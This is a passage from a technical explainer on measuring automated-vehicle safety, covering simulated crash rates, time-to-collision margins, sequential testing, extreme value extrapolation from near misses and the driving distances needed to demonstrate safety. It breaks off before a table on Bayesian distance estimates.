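The testers don't need to know how the tested software works, because they use a model of a human driver to estimate the chance that a manoeuvre leads to a crash. If the tested vehicle has weaknesses that a human driver lacks, the estimated crash rate is still correct on average but takes more laps to stabilise.

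In about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. The human rate, from Michigan crash records, is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles. A moderate error in the simulation could not account for a thousandfold difference.

The laps also exposed faults that staged cases could easily miss. Autoware got stuck at a small roundabout, but only when an entering car was in one position. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In other laps, Autoware had the right of way and slowed down for an aggressive driver only once that driver was already in its path.

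The estimate has two main limits. The researchers bypassed perception, the part of the system that recognises objects from sensor data, and gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users. This probably makes the rate too low, because a real vehicle would also have crashes caused by overlooking or misjudging something. The test also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

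The second limit is the realism of the simulated traffic. The simulated drivers sometimes ignore a neighbouring car for a while, as inattentive people do. The researchers adjusted the frequency of several kinds of human error until the simulated crash types matched real records. Simulated human drivers then crashed at 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, very close to the real rate. This match is reassuring, but it results partly from the tuning and covers only crashes among human drivers. It does not show how people would react to a car that stops in the middle of a junction, as Autoware sometimes did, because it predicts that another driver will run a red light.

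The team also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around the track among virtual cars. Several laps produced crashes like those in the simulation, which confirms that the method works with a real vehicle. However, they bypassed perception here too and did not estimate a crash rate.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object that a crash rate of this kind is only as accurate as the traffic data behind it. They instead measure the share of all physically possible scenarios that are dangerous for a vehicle. If 5 of 100 evenly spaced combinations of gap and speed end in a collision, the result is 5%, however rare those combinations are on the road. They argue that this measure ranks very safe vehicles in nearly the same order as crash rates would. It may therefore suit comparisons between such vehicles, but it is not a crash rate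 in traffic, and it depends on the range of gaps considered.

### Analysing the margins

Comparing safety margins, which a violation count leaves out, can reveal a difference between two vehicles with the same violation rate. Suppose the lowest TTC in each of the 36 hypothetical sequences averages 4.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. A new software version then averages 5.2 seconds in 36 comparable sequences, with the same standard deviation. If neither version has a violation at the 1.5-second threshold, both counts are zero. A t-test on the averages gives a p-value of 0.015, which is fairly strong evidence that the new version keeps larger margins.

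The same principle applies to robots in general. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares robot control programs either by pass-or-fail results or by partial credit for progress on a task. It finds that partial credit can reduce the number of trials further than better stopping rules alone can.

Comparing averages requires a finite value for every sequence, so the team may have to use inverse TTC or another indicator. The average also describes typical driving rather than the worst moments. A new version could leave larger gaps in most encounters and still react later in a few.

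The margins can also be used to predict how often TTC would fall below 1.5 seconds, but the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. With an average of 4.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.7, a normal distribution puts 5.6% of encounters below the limit, while a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the safe side, puts 0.7% there. Thirty-six values are too few to show which shape is right. Extreme value models are fitted only to the most dangerous values, so they don't require an overall shape, but they need other assumptions.

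#### Margins that allow for difficulty

A low TTC means something different in a hard case than in an easy one. In a close cut-in, even a perfect driver will record a small value. The Mcity researchers therefore compare the lowest TTC with two reference values for the same case, one for a vehicle that brakes immediately and one for a vehicle that brakes after 1.5 seconds, a typical human delay:

$$\text{normalised TTC} = \frac{\ln(\text{TTC}_{\text{immediate}}) - \ln(\text{TTC}_{\text{observed}})}{\ln(\text{TTC}_{\text{immediate}}) - \ln(\text{TTC}_{\text{delayed}})}.$$

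A score of 0 matches immediate braking, and a score of 1 matches the delayed driver. If the lowest TTC would be 2 seconds with immediate braking and 0.8 seconds with delayed braking, an observed value of 1.2 seconds scores 0.56, which is in the normal range. A team can use these scores to pool hard and easy cases without treating every hard case as bad driving.

Runs that pass can differ widely in their safety margins, as Part II shows. When a car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware had no collisions in 108 runs, but in 31 of them its front drew level with the other car's rear or passed it. At the crosswalk, Autoware usually waited several seconds longer than necessary, but in six runs it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it.

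In the 108 cut-in runs, Autoware's average braking stayed between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², whatever the situation required. A vehicle that always brakes at about 2 m/s² will have trouble with a cut-in that requires 5 m/s². At least 43 of the runs were graded high, which means a required braking of 4.41 m/s² or more. But the required braking calculated from the recorded runs exceeded 2 m/s² in only two. The grading and the later calculation may define the task differently. If they don't, most of the hard cases were much easier than planned, and the pass is weaker evidence than the grades suggest.

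The margins can also show errors in the count. With the oncoming car in Autoware's lane, 44 of 153 runs had no recorded collision, although Autoware never steered away. In 24 of those 44, the recording ended before the two cars met. Excluding those 24 runs raises the collision rate from 71% (109 of 153) to 84% (109 of 129).

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A team that extends a fixed-length test after each violation gives a bad vehicle extra chances to pass. Suppose the team wants to show that its violation rate is below 10%. A fixed-length test needs 29 sequences without a violation, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. If the team checks after 29, 46 and 61 sequences and stops at the first success, a vehicle with a true rate of 10% passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

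*AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot control programs, notes this problem. It also points out that many robotics studies use statistical formulas that are accurate only for large samples, although tests on real machines are often too small for them.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. Many recent ones use an e-value, a running score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average if the claim under test is true. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that this property limits the chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the score. The test rejects the claim at the 5% level when the score reaches 20, because that happens at most one time in 20 if the claim is true.

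Suppose the hypothetical team tests the claim that its vehicle's violation rate is at least 10%, and expects a rate of about 2%. Each clean sequence multiplies the score by 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.089, and each violation multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as the method requires.

| Violations so far | Sequences needed with the e-value | Sequences in a fixed test planned for that number |
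|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 29 |
| 1 | 56 | 46 |
| 2 | 75 | 61 |

With the e-value, the team needs more sequences in every row but doesn't have to choose the row beforehand. It can continue after a violation, whereas a team with a 29-sequence plan would have to start again. The team must still choose the 10% and the 2% before the first drive. Rejecting the claim shows only that the rate was below 10% for at least part of the test. The rate could still have been higher at other times, for example after dark.

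*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) combines sequential testing with margin analysis. Its method can monitor whether a measured value falls to or below a chosen limit, so a team could run the same calculation for several TTC limits if it adjusted for the number of limits tested.

Sequential tests reduce the number of trials most when two systems differ clearly. In *Beyond Binary Success*, they needed 25% to 35% fewer simulated trials than fixed batches of 1,000 per system, or roughly 500 to 700 fewer per comparison. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a version for small numbers of trials. The evaluator sets the error level and the maximum number of trials in advance, and after each pair of trials the test either continues or stops with a decision. Whatever the maximum, some differences between systems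 will be too small to detect.

The saving is much smaller when the goal is to show that a rate is very low. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* examines the classic method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, for road testing. At a 1% error level, it can finish with less driving than a zero-event test only if the testers accept a more than 92% chance of failing a vehicle that is good enough. Its main advantage is that one event does not force the team to restart. The paper also reports a published application in which the two rates being compared were set too leniently, so the test no longer limited the chance of passing an unacceptable vehicle.

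### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated runs are cheap but may be wrong, so a team can't simply add them to the real ones. It can, however, use real runs to correct them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, a standard statistical method. The team drives $n$ real sequences and simulates the same $n$ situations, then simulates $k$ further situations without driving them. With $F$ for a real measurement and $G$ for a simulated one, the estimate of the real average is

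$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

Suppose the closest distance to another vehicle averages 9.0 metres in the 36 real sequences and 8.6 metres in their simulated copies. In 1,000 further simulated situations, it averages 8.0 metres. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 9.0 − 8.6 + 8.0 = 8.4 metres. This corrects for the simulated distances being 0.4 metres too low and for the 36 situations being easier than average.

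The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F).$$

With 1,000 extra simulations, the 36 real sequences would be as informative as about 165 if the correlation were 0.9, but only as informative as 44 if it were 0.43.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving at intersections, using 138 real drives, their simulated copies and 781 further simulations. For the average closest distance, the correlation was above 0.99, and the result was as precise as 807 real drives would have given. They also tested a measure closer to a violation rate, the share of cases with a TTC below 1 second. For this, they used a simulation in which other road users follow fixed paths to predict the results of one with reactive traffic, which takes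 more compute. The correlation at intersections was only about 0.43, so the raw predictions helped little. A neural network trained to improve the predictions helped more.

Training such a network uses real runs, which can offset much of the gain. In a test with a four-legged robot, simulated and real results had a correlation of only 0.07. A learned correction raised this to 0.62, but training it took 50 of the 200 real runs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

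The method also assumes that the real and simulated situations are random samples of the driving in question. For this reason, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which uses a closely related technique called prediction-powered inference, randomly selects which simulated environments to repeat with a real robot. If the hypothetical team repeated only the situations that looked safe enough for the road, it would measure the simulator's error in easy traffic and use it to correct results for hard traffic. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, and that their method estimates averages, not rare extremes.

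If none of the 36 real sequences contains a violation, the real results have no measurable correlation with the simulated ones, so the best $\beta$ is zero and the simulations drop out of the estimate. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 keeps them in, but the upper bound may be no tighter. Suppose the simulated and real results match in all 36 sequences, and the simulator finds violations in 2% of the additional situations. The combined estimate is 2%, but 36 matches are still consistent with the simulator missing a real violation in up to 8% of encounters. An upper bound that allows for such misses is about 10%, no better than the 8% from the real sequences alone. The team would gain more by applying the method to a margin such as the closest distance, which varies between sequences even when no violation occurs.

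## From violations to collision risk

Safety violations matter mainly because they may indicate collision risk. A city deciding which of two junctions to rebuild needs to know only whether the one with more violations also has more collisions. A regulator deciding whether a vehicle may drive without a safety driver also needs the probability of a collision. Evidence that violations rank places correctly is not enough to estimate that probability, because the ranking could be the same whether one violation in a thousand or one in a million leads to a collision.

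### Near misses as stand-ins for crashes

According to *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), Guo and colleagues proposed two tests for using near-crashes to study driver distraction. The first is whether near-crashes and crashes have similar causes, and the second is whether their frequencies are strongly correlated.

Hard braking and crashes at a junction can be correlated even if they have different causes. Suppose drivers often brake hard because the traffic lights change early, while the crashes happen when left-turning drivers overlook cyclists. Both counts rise with traffic, so they are correlated, but retiming the lights would reduce only the hard braking. Validation studies mostly check the correlation, because checking causes requires investigating individual crashes.

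Li, Shahane and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared hard-braking events, rather than near misses, with crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Google's Android Auto software uses wheel speed to detect when a car slows more sharply than a set limit. The crash data came from ten years of police reports. In monthly counts, about 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had a reported crash.

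The researchers used a negative binomial regression, the usual model for crash counts that vary more between segments than pure chance would produce:

$$\text{expected crashes} = \text{vehicle miles} \times e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{braking rate}) + \dots}$$

The dots stand for road type, number of lanes, ramps and curvature. The vehicle miles account for exposure, and the coefficient $\beta_1$ shows how the crash rate changes with the rate of hard braking.

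| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient $\beta_1$ (standard error) | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
| Crash rate if the braking rate doubles | 17% higher | 1.4% higher |
| Crash rate if the braking rate is ten times as high | 70% higher | 5% higher |
| Crash rate if the segment contains a ramp | 68% higher | 3.5 times as high |

Both coefficients are statistically significant, and the paper describes the relationship as "strong and direct". That description is fair for Virginia, but in California the association is very small and reaches significance because the sample is so large.

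One Californian freeway segment, where two freeways meet, has an on-ramp and an off-ramp about 100 metres apart and had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Its rate of hard braking is over 70 times the state's freeway average. With the Californian coefficient, a seventyfold difference in hard braking corresponds to a crash rate only 9% higher, so in the model the ramps account for far more of the danger than the braking does.

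The true relation may be stronger than these coefficients indicate. The braking data cover only September 2025, and one month of data gives a noisy rate on a quiet road. Noise in an explanatory variable usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. The crashes also happened in earlier years, so the coefficients can reflect only factors that stay constant over time, such as road layout and local driving habits.

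The study did not test whether hard braking and crashes have the same causes. Li, Shahane and colleagues interpret hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre, but a driver who is looking at a phone may hit the car ahead without braking.

### Ranking and absolute risk

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that indicators such as TTC are reliable for ranking encounters by severity, but not for quantifying absolute risk. Many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about what a value between 1 and 2.5 seconds means. The correlation between these indicators and crashes also varies with location, threshold and study design. Salah and colleagues also note that counting near misses below a threshold does not by itself show how likely a crash is.

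The hard-braking data support this argument. Dividing the average braking rate by the average crash rate gives the approximate number of hard-braking events per crash:

| Road type (California / Virginia) | Hard braking per 1,000 miles | Crashes per million miles | Hard braking per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 30 / 20 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 4,000 / 2,900 |
| Arterial roads | 30 / 30 | 7.0 / 8.1 | 4,300 / 3,700 |
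| Highways with ordinary junctions | 20 / 2 | 6.2 / 6.4 | 3,200 / 300 |
| Freeways | 3 / 3 | 5.1 / 2.1 | 600 / 1,400 |

The ratio ranges from about 300 to 4,300. Using the ratio from Californian arterial roads to predict crashes on Virginian highways would give less than a tenth of the actual number.

Even the ranking can be wrong when the roads differ. In Virginia, highways with ordinary junctions had slightly less hard braking than freeways but three times the crash rate. The hard-braking figure for those highways, 2 per 1,000 miles, could be a misprint, since the Californian figure is ten times as high. But drivers on such highways may also misjudge crossing traffic and crash without braking first. Ranking is most reliable when it compares similar places using the same indicator, and less reliable when it compares different vehicles. In the track tests that Singh and colleagues analysed,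 two indicators ranked the same two cars in opposite orders.

Some of the disagreement may come from the crash records. Li, Cao and colleagues report that police records miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes. This makes the absolute crash rate too low, but it doesn't change the ranking of places if the missing share is the same everywhere. The ranking can be wrong if, for example, rural drivers report a smaller share of their minor crashes than city drivers do.

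### From human drivers to automated vehicles

The hard-braking study used data from human drivers and compared road segments rather than individual drivers. Segments with more frequent hard braking tended to have more crashes, but this doesn't mean that a vehicle that brakes hard more often than another on the same road will crash more often.

The relation between violations and collisions depends on what happens after the limit is broken:

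$$\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{encounter}} = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{encounter}} \times \frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{violation}}.$$

For human drivers, the last term depends on how often people look away, how quickly they react and how hard they brake. An automated vehicle differs in all three. Suppose vehicle A follows other cars closely but reacts almost at once. Vehicle B keeps generous gaps, and most of its few violations happen because its sensors have missed something, so it often doesn't brake. These invented numbers show what could happen:

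| | Violations per 100 encounters | Collisions per 10,000 violations | Collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Vehicle A | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Vehicle B | 0.5 | 200 | 10 |

Vehicle B has the lowest violation rate but the highest collision rate. A team that applied the human ratio to Vehicle B's violation rate would expect 0.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters instead of 10.

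Real systems differ from people in ways that could change the ratio. In the Mcity simulations, when a car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware braked at about 2 m/s² on average, regardless of how much braking the situation required. Human drivers brake harder when the gap is shorter, so a given TTC is probably more dangerous with Autoware than with a human driver. Unexpected braking can also reduce violations with the car in front while causing more collisions with the car behind.

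Once its fleet has had enough collisions, a developer can test whether the relationship between violations and collisions holds for its own vehicles. It could compare the two across cities, road types or software versions, as Li, Shahane and colleagues did across road segments. It should also check whether the vehicles' collisions begin in the same way as their violations. If most violations are short gaps in traffic jams and most collisions happen at junctions, a lower violation rate is weak evidence of lower collision risk, even if the two have fallen together so far.

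### Extrapolating from near misses to a collision

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the share of violations that end in contact without using crash records. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any they have measured. Songchitruksa and Tarko brought it to road safety in 2006, when they estimated right-angle crashes at junctions from observed PET values. With TTC, the method works as follows:

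1. Take the lowest TTC in each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it. An encounter at 1.2 seconds becomes −1.2. Larger values are now more dangerous, and a collision lies at zero.
2. Choose a threshold, for example −1.5, and keep only the encounters beyond it. These are the exceedances, which here are the violations of a 1.5-second limit.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to how far each one went past the threshold. An encounter at 1.2 seconds went 0.3 seconds past it.
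4. Use the fitted curve to calculate what share of exceedances would reach zero.
5. Multiply that share by the violation rate to get the collision probability per encounter.

The generalised Pareto distribution is the natural choice because, for a wide range of original distributions, the values beyond a high enough threshold follow it approximately. The team therefore doesn't need to know how TTC is distributed in ordinary driving. The probability that an exceedance goes more than $y$ seconds past the threshold is

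$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how far exceedances typically go past the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail has an end point, beyond which the probability is zero; otherwise, the tail has no end.

A collision is 1.5 seconds past the threshold, so setting $y = 1.5$ gives the collision probability per exceedance. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use the same formula. With a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.2, the result is

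$$\left(1 - 0.2 \times \frac{1.5}{0.4}\right)^{5} = 0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%.$$

The table keeps the scale at 0.4 and changes only the shape.

| Shape | Exceedances with TTC below 1 s | Exceedances with TTC below 0.5 s | Collision probability per exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| −0.1 | 26% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| −0.2 | 24% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| −0.25 | 22% | 2.0% | 0.0015% |
| −0.3 | 21% | 1.0% | exactly 0 |

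Changing the shape parameter from −0.1 to −0.25 divides the estimated collision probability by about 600. At −0.3, the tail ends at a TTC of 0.17 seconds, so the estimated probability is zero. This zero results from the formula and is not evidence that the vehicle cannot crash.

The observable part of the tail hardly changes with the shape parameter. Of 100 exceedances, about 26 would have a TTC below 1 second if the shape were −0.1, and about 21 if it were −0.3. Chance alone often moves such a count by four or more. The expected counts below half a second are about six and one, which is a larger proportional difference, but both counts are small.

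For a negative shape in this range, the standard error of the shape estimate is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ exceedances. If the true shape is −0.2, 30 exceedances give a 95% interval from about −0.49 to 0.09. With the scale still at 0.4, the collision probability could then be from zero to 4% per exceedance. Narrowing the interval to between −0.3 and −0.1 takes about 250 exceedances. If one encounter in 36 is a violation, the team would need to record about 9,000 encounters. Even then, the collision probability could range from zero to 0.9% per exceedance.

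Uncertainty about the shape parameter makes the collision estimate uncertain too. With a violation rate of 2%, changing the shape from −0.1 to −0.25 changes the estimate from one collision in about 5,500 encounters to one in about 3.3 million. The estimate counts any contact as a collision, from a scrape at walking pace to a fatal crash, because TTC does not measure severity.

### No violations, no tail

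The hypothetical vehicle had no TTC below 1.5 seconds in 36 sequences, so there are no exceedances to which an extreme value model could be fitted. Software for these models will return an error, and using the observed violation rate of zero in the last step would give a meaningless collision probability of zero.

Raising the threshold helps little. The vehicle has four exceedances at 2 seconds and nine at 3 seconds, while researchers often treat 30 extreme values as the minimum for a fit. Reaching 30 would require including almost all 36 encounters, but the theory applies only to the extreme ones. Even with the nine values below 3 seconds, the standard error of the shape parameter would be about 0.27, almost as large as the full range of shape parameters in the table.

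The team could combine its 8% upper bound on the violation rate with a tail from another dataset. If 0.9% of exceedances end in a collision, the bound becomes one collision in about 1,400 encounters. If the share is 0.0015%, the bound becomes one in about 800,000, but that low risk would come almost entirely from the other dataset. If that dataset describes human drivers, the calculation also assumes that the automated vehicle's violations end in a collision as often as human drivers' violations do.

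If a vehicle is on a collision course with another road user and the two collide, TTC falls to zero, so the collision counts as a violation. The 8% upper bound on the violation rate from the 36 sequences therefore also applies to these collisions, without needing a tail distribution taken from other data. However, this bound is far too high to be of practical use.

### Models fitted to automated-vehicle recordings

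Automated vehicles record the movements of everyone around them, which makes their data attractive for this method. Two studies by a group at Texas A&M University use such recordings. Both fit the lowest TTC from each block of data, a variant known as block maxima because the sign of TTC is reversed. With a location parameter $\mu$, which is negative here, the probability of a collision in a block is

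$$P(\text{collision}) = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left[1 - \xi\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The shape $\xi$ has the same meaning as before, and the result is just as sensitive to it.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings by Waymo vehicles at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts 20 seconds, and each pair of vehicles with a two-dimensional TTC below 3 seconds forms a block. Each site produced 45 to 108 blocks. The paper pools the two sites in each city and lets the parameters depend on the speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles.

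In Phoenix, adding speeds and accelerations to the model moved the estimated shape from −0.55 to about 0.02. In the worked example, the same change in shape would raise the collision probability per exceedance from zero to 2.7%. The model with speeds and accelerations fits the data better, but the large change shows that the estimated shape depends heavily on what else the model includes.

The researchers could not compare their estimates with recorded crashes, because Waymo had removed the exact places, dates and times from the data. They instead divided the near misses into two parts, fitted the model to one and predicted the other. Adding up their results for the six sites gives:

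| TTC below | Near misses predicted | Near misses observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83 | 76 |
| 0.5 s | 22 | 15 |
| 0.3 s | 9 | 6 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 2 |

The predictions are close at 0.9 seconds but proportionally worse nearer to a collision. The last rows contain very few events, so chance could explain much of the gap, but the curve has the weakest support in the range that matters most for collisions.

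In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied a similar model to Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using the public Argoverse 2 recordings. They divided the road into 10 intersections and 18 stretches between them, and included near misses with kerbs and medians as well as with other vehicles. They did not let the model's shape parameter vary with speed or road layout, because with so few extreme values the estimate would have become unstable.

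Crash records existed for this road, but their locations were too imprecise to match with the near misses. The researchers therefore tested whether the model could pick out the most severe near misses in the 30% of data they had held back. For two vehicles between intersections, the model gave a randomly chosen severe near miss a higher risk than a randomly chosen milder one 89% of the time. The figure was 82% for two vehicles at intersections, 79% for near misses with kerbs and 75% for those with medians.

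Those scores measure ranking, so a model could give every near miss a risk a thousand times too high and still score 0.89. When the researchers compared expected and observed numbers, the model again predicted too many of the most severe near misses. They describe the output as a measure of crash-prone conflicts, not a prediction of crashes. The Argoverse 2 recordings deliberately favour unusual and busy situations, so even a perfect model of them would overstate the risk in ordinary traffic.

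As in the worked example, the collision probability under the fitted parameters can drop abruptly to zero. It is exactly zero for two vehicles at intersections when all explanatory variables are zero, because the tail ends at a TTC of about 1.1 seconds. The probability becomes positive only when variables such as the difference in speed shift the whole distribution towards a collision. A simpler version of the model, fitted to the same near misses, has a shape parameter of −0.31 instead of −0.68.

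In both studies, the automated vehicle served mainly as a moving sensor, and many of the near misses were between human drivers nearby, so neither study measures how safely the automated vehicle drove. To estimate its own vehicle's collision risk, a developer must keep only the encounters that involve that vehicle, which leaves far fewer extreme values.

### Can anyone verify the shape of the tail?

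Li, Cao and colleagues object that extreme value models depend on strong assumptions about the shape of the tail, which are hard to verify. A team fitting such a model has no collisions to check whether the curve is accurate in the range that represents them.

The team can check whether the estimated shape stays consistent across thresholds. If the generalised Pareto distribution holds beyond one threshold, it also holds beyond every stricter one, with the same shape and a predictable change in scale. In the worked example with a shape of −0.2, moving the threshold from 1.5 seconds to 1 second should reduce the scale from 0.4 to 0.3. If the estimated shape keeps drifting as the threshold gets stricter, the first threshold was too lenient. A stable shape is reassuring, but each stricter threshold leaves fewer values, so the check loses statistical power as the threshold approaches a collision.

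Another reply is to try the method where collisions do occur. In *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018), 100 volunteers in a driving simulator overtook slower cars on two-lane rural roads. They completed 1,287 passes and had nine head-on collisions. In 463 of the completed passes, the TTC to the oncoming car was below 1.5 seconds when the driver returned to the lane. The researchers fitted a block maxima model to these 463 values and left the collisions out.

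The best model predicted a head-on collision in about 2% of the critical passes. Collisions actually occurred in 9 of 472, or 1.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 3.1%. This agreement is good evidence that near misses can be enough to predict collisions.

The agreement is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers compared several TTC cut-offs and considered, among other things, how well each predicted the observed collisions before choosing 1.5 seconds. The generalised Pareto version's estimates for head-on collisions were far from the observed share. The published interval for the prediction, 1.92% to 1.98%, is also much too narrow. Changing the shape parameter by one standard error in either direction, with the other parameters at their average values, gives results of about 0.9% and 2.4%.

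The task was also easier in the simulator than it is on the road, because one critical pass in 50 ended in a collision and the model had to extrapolate only a little beyond the data. For a vehicle that collides once in a million encounters, it would have to extrapolate much further, and an error in the shape could distort the estimate more.

Liu, Prato and Markkula tested the method on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated five separate hours of traffic at each junction, once with a conventional rule-based driver model and once with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They then extrapolated from the near misses in each simulation and compared the results with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

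Predictions from the machine-learning model were in line with the crash records. The near misses from the rule-based model did not allow meaningful predictions, probably because the researchers had not adjusted the model to the particular junctions. The success of the extreme value method therefore depended on how realistic the simulated near misses were. A team that applies the method to simulated violations by its own vehicle faces the same risk.

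Three years of crash records provide only a weak test of the predictions. If a junction had three crashes in that time, its true rate could be from 0.2 to 2.9 a year, and many predictions would fall within that range. The records also come from human drivers. The study supports using the method to estimate crashes at junctions within a broad range, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish a good automated vehicle from a very good one.

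Li, Cao and colleagues instead propose varying the circumstances of real near misses in a detailed simulation to see which variations end in a collision. For example, a driver who braked in time might be made to brake half a second later on a wet road. This method needs no formula for the tail, but it does need a model of how people behave just before a crash, and data on those moments are scarce. The difficulty showed in the Leeds study, where collisions in the machine-learning simulation predicted the real crash frequency poorly, although extrapolating from near misses in the same simulation worked.

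A team with enough violations to fit a tail should therefore publish the collision probability across the range of tail shapes consistent with its data, and for several thresholds. If the estimates range from zero risk to one collision in 5,000 encounters, readers can see that the violations have not determined the risk, which a single estimate would hide.

Statistical checks on the shape cannot reveal collisions that arise in a different way from the near misses. Cavadas and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. This is another form of the test of similar causes. Suppose an automated vehicle's ordinary near misses point to one collision per million encounters, but once in 100,000 encounters the vehicle also fails to detect a stationary car and drives into it without braking. The true rate is then 11 collisions per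 million. Recording more ordinary near misses would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be one eleventh of the true rate.

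## How much driving a claim about collisions needs

A developer who counts collisions directly doesn't have to extrapolate from near misses, but needs far more driving. The zero-violation formula works for miles as well as sequences. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's event rate is below $r$ per mile, the vehicle must drive

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

miles without an event.

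*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND Corporation, made this argument well known. It started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

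| Human benchmark | Events per 100 million miles | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Vehicles in reported crashes | about 300 | 1.0 million |

The last row, which is not from the RAND study, differs from the row above because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's safety page lists 5.9 million police-reported crashes nationally in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A test fleet records every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so the second figure is the right benchmark. Using the first would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

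A million miles is a minimum, and many good vehicles would crash before reaching it. A vehicle that crashes half as often as human drivers has a 22% chance of covering a million miles without a crash. Once crashes occur, the developer has to compare the vehicle's rate with the human rate, which takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a fatality rate 20% below the human one would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For reported crashes, it would need 65 million miles.

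### From miles to encounters

Comparing these distances with a test that counts sequences requires the number of encounters per mile. Suppose it is five. A human-like rate of 3 collisions per million miles is then

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{-6}}{5} = 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

per encounter, or 6 in ten million. Supporting a claim to that rate takes about five million encounters without a collision. The hypothetical team has 36. Its 8% upper bound, which also applies to collisions, is about 130,000 times the human-like rate.

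The number of encounters needed depends on how often they happen. The hypothetical vehicle had only 0.6 encounters per mile, so 600,000 would be enough. The distance needed is a million miles regardless of the encounter rate, so a team should state its collision claim in miles or publish its number of encounters per mile.

The hypothetical record looks no stronger when measured in miles, because driving 60 miles without a collision rules out only rates above one every 20 miles. Autoware, which crashed about once every 330 miles in the Mcity simulation, would complete 60 miles of that simulation without a crash 83% of the time.

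### Counting what the developer already knew

The RAND calculation ignores everything a developer learned before the road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, include that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. This method works from a partial belief instead of a complete prior distribution:

1. The assessor names an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, such as a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and states a confidence $\theta$ that the vehicle already meets it.
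2. Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method picks the one that leaves the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.
3. For a record without failures, this worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal. It puts the rest just above the claimed limit $p$, where clean driving does least to rule it out.
4. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of clean miles at which confidence in a rate no higher than $p$ reaches 95%:

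$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\left(19 \times \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence. With $p$ at the human fatality rate and $\varepsilon$ 100 times lower, the formula gives these distances:

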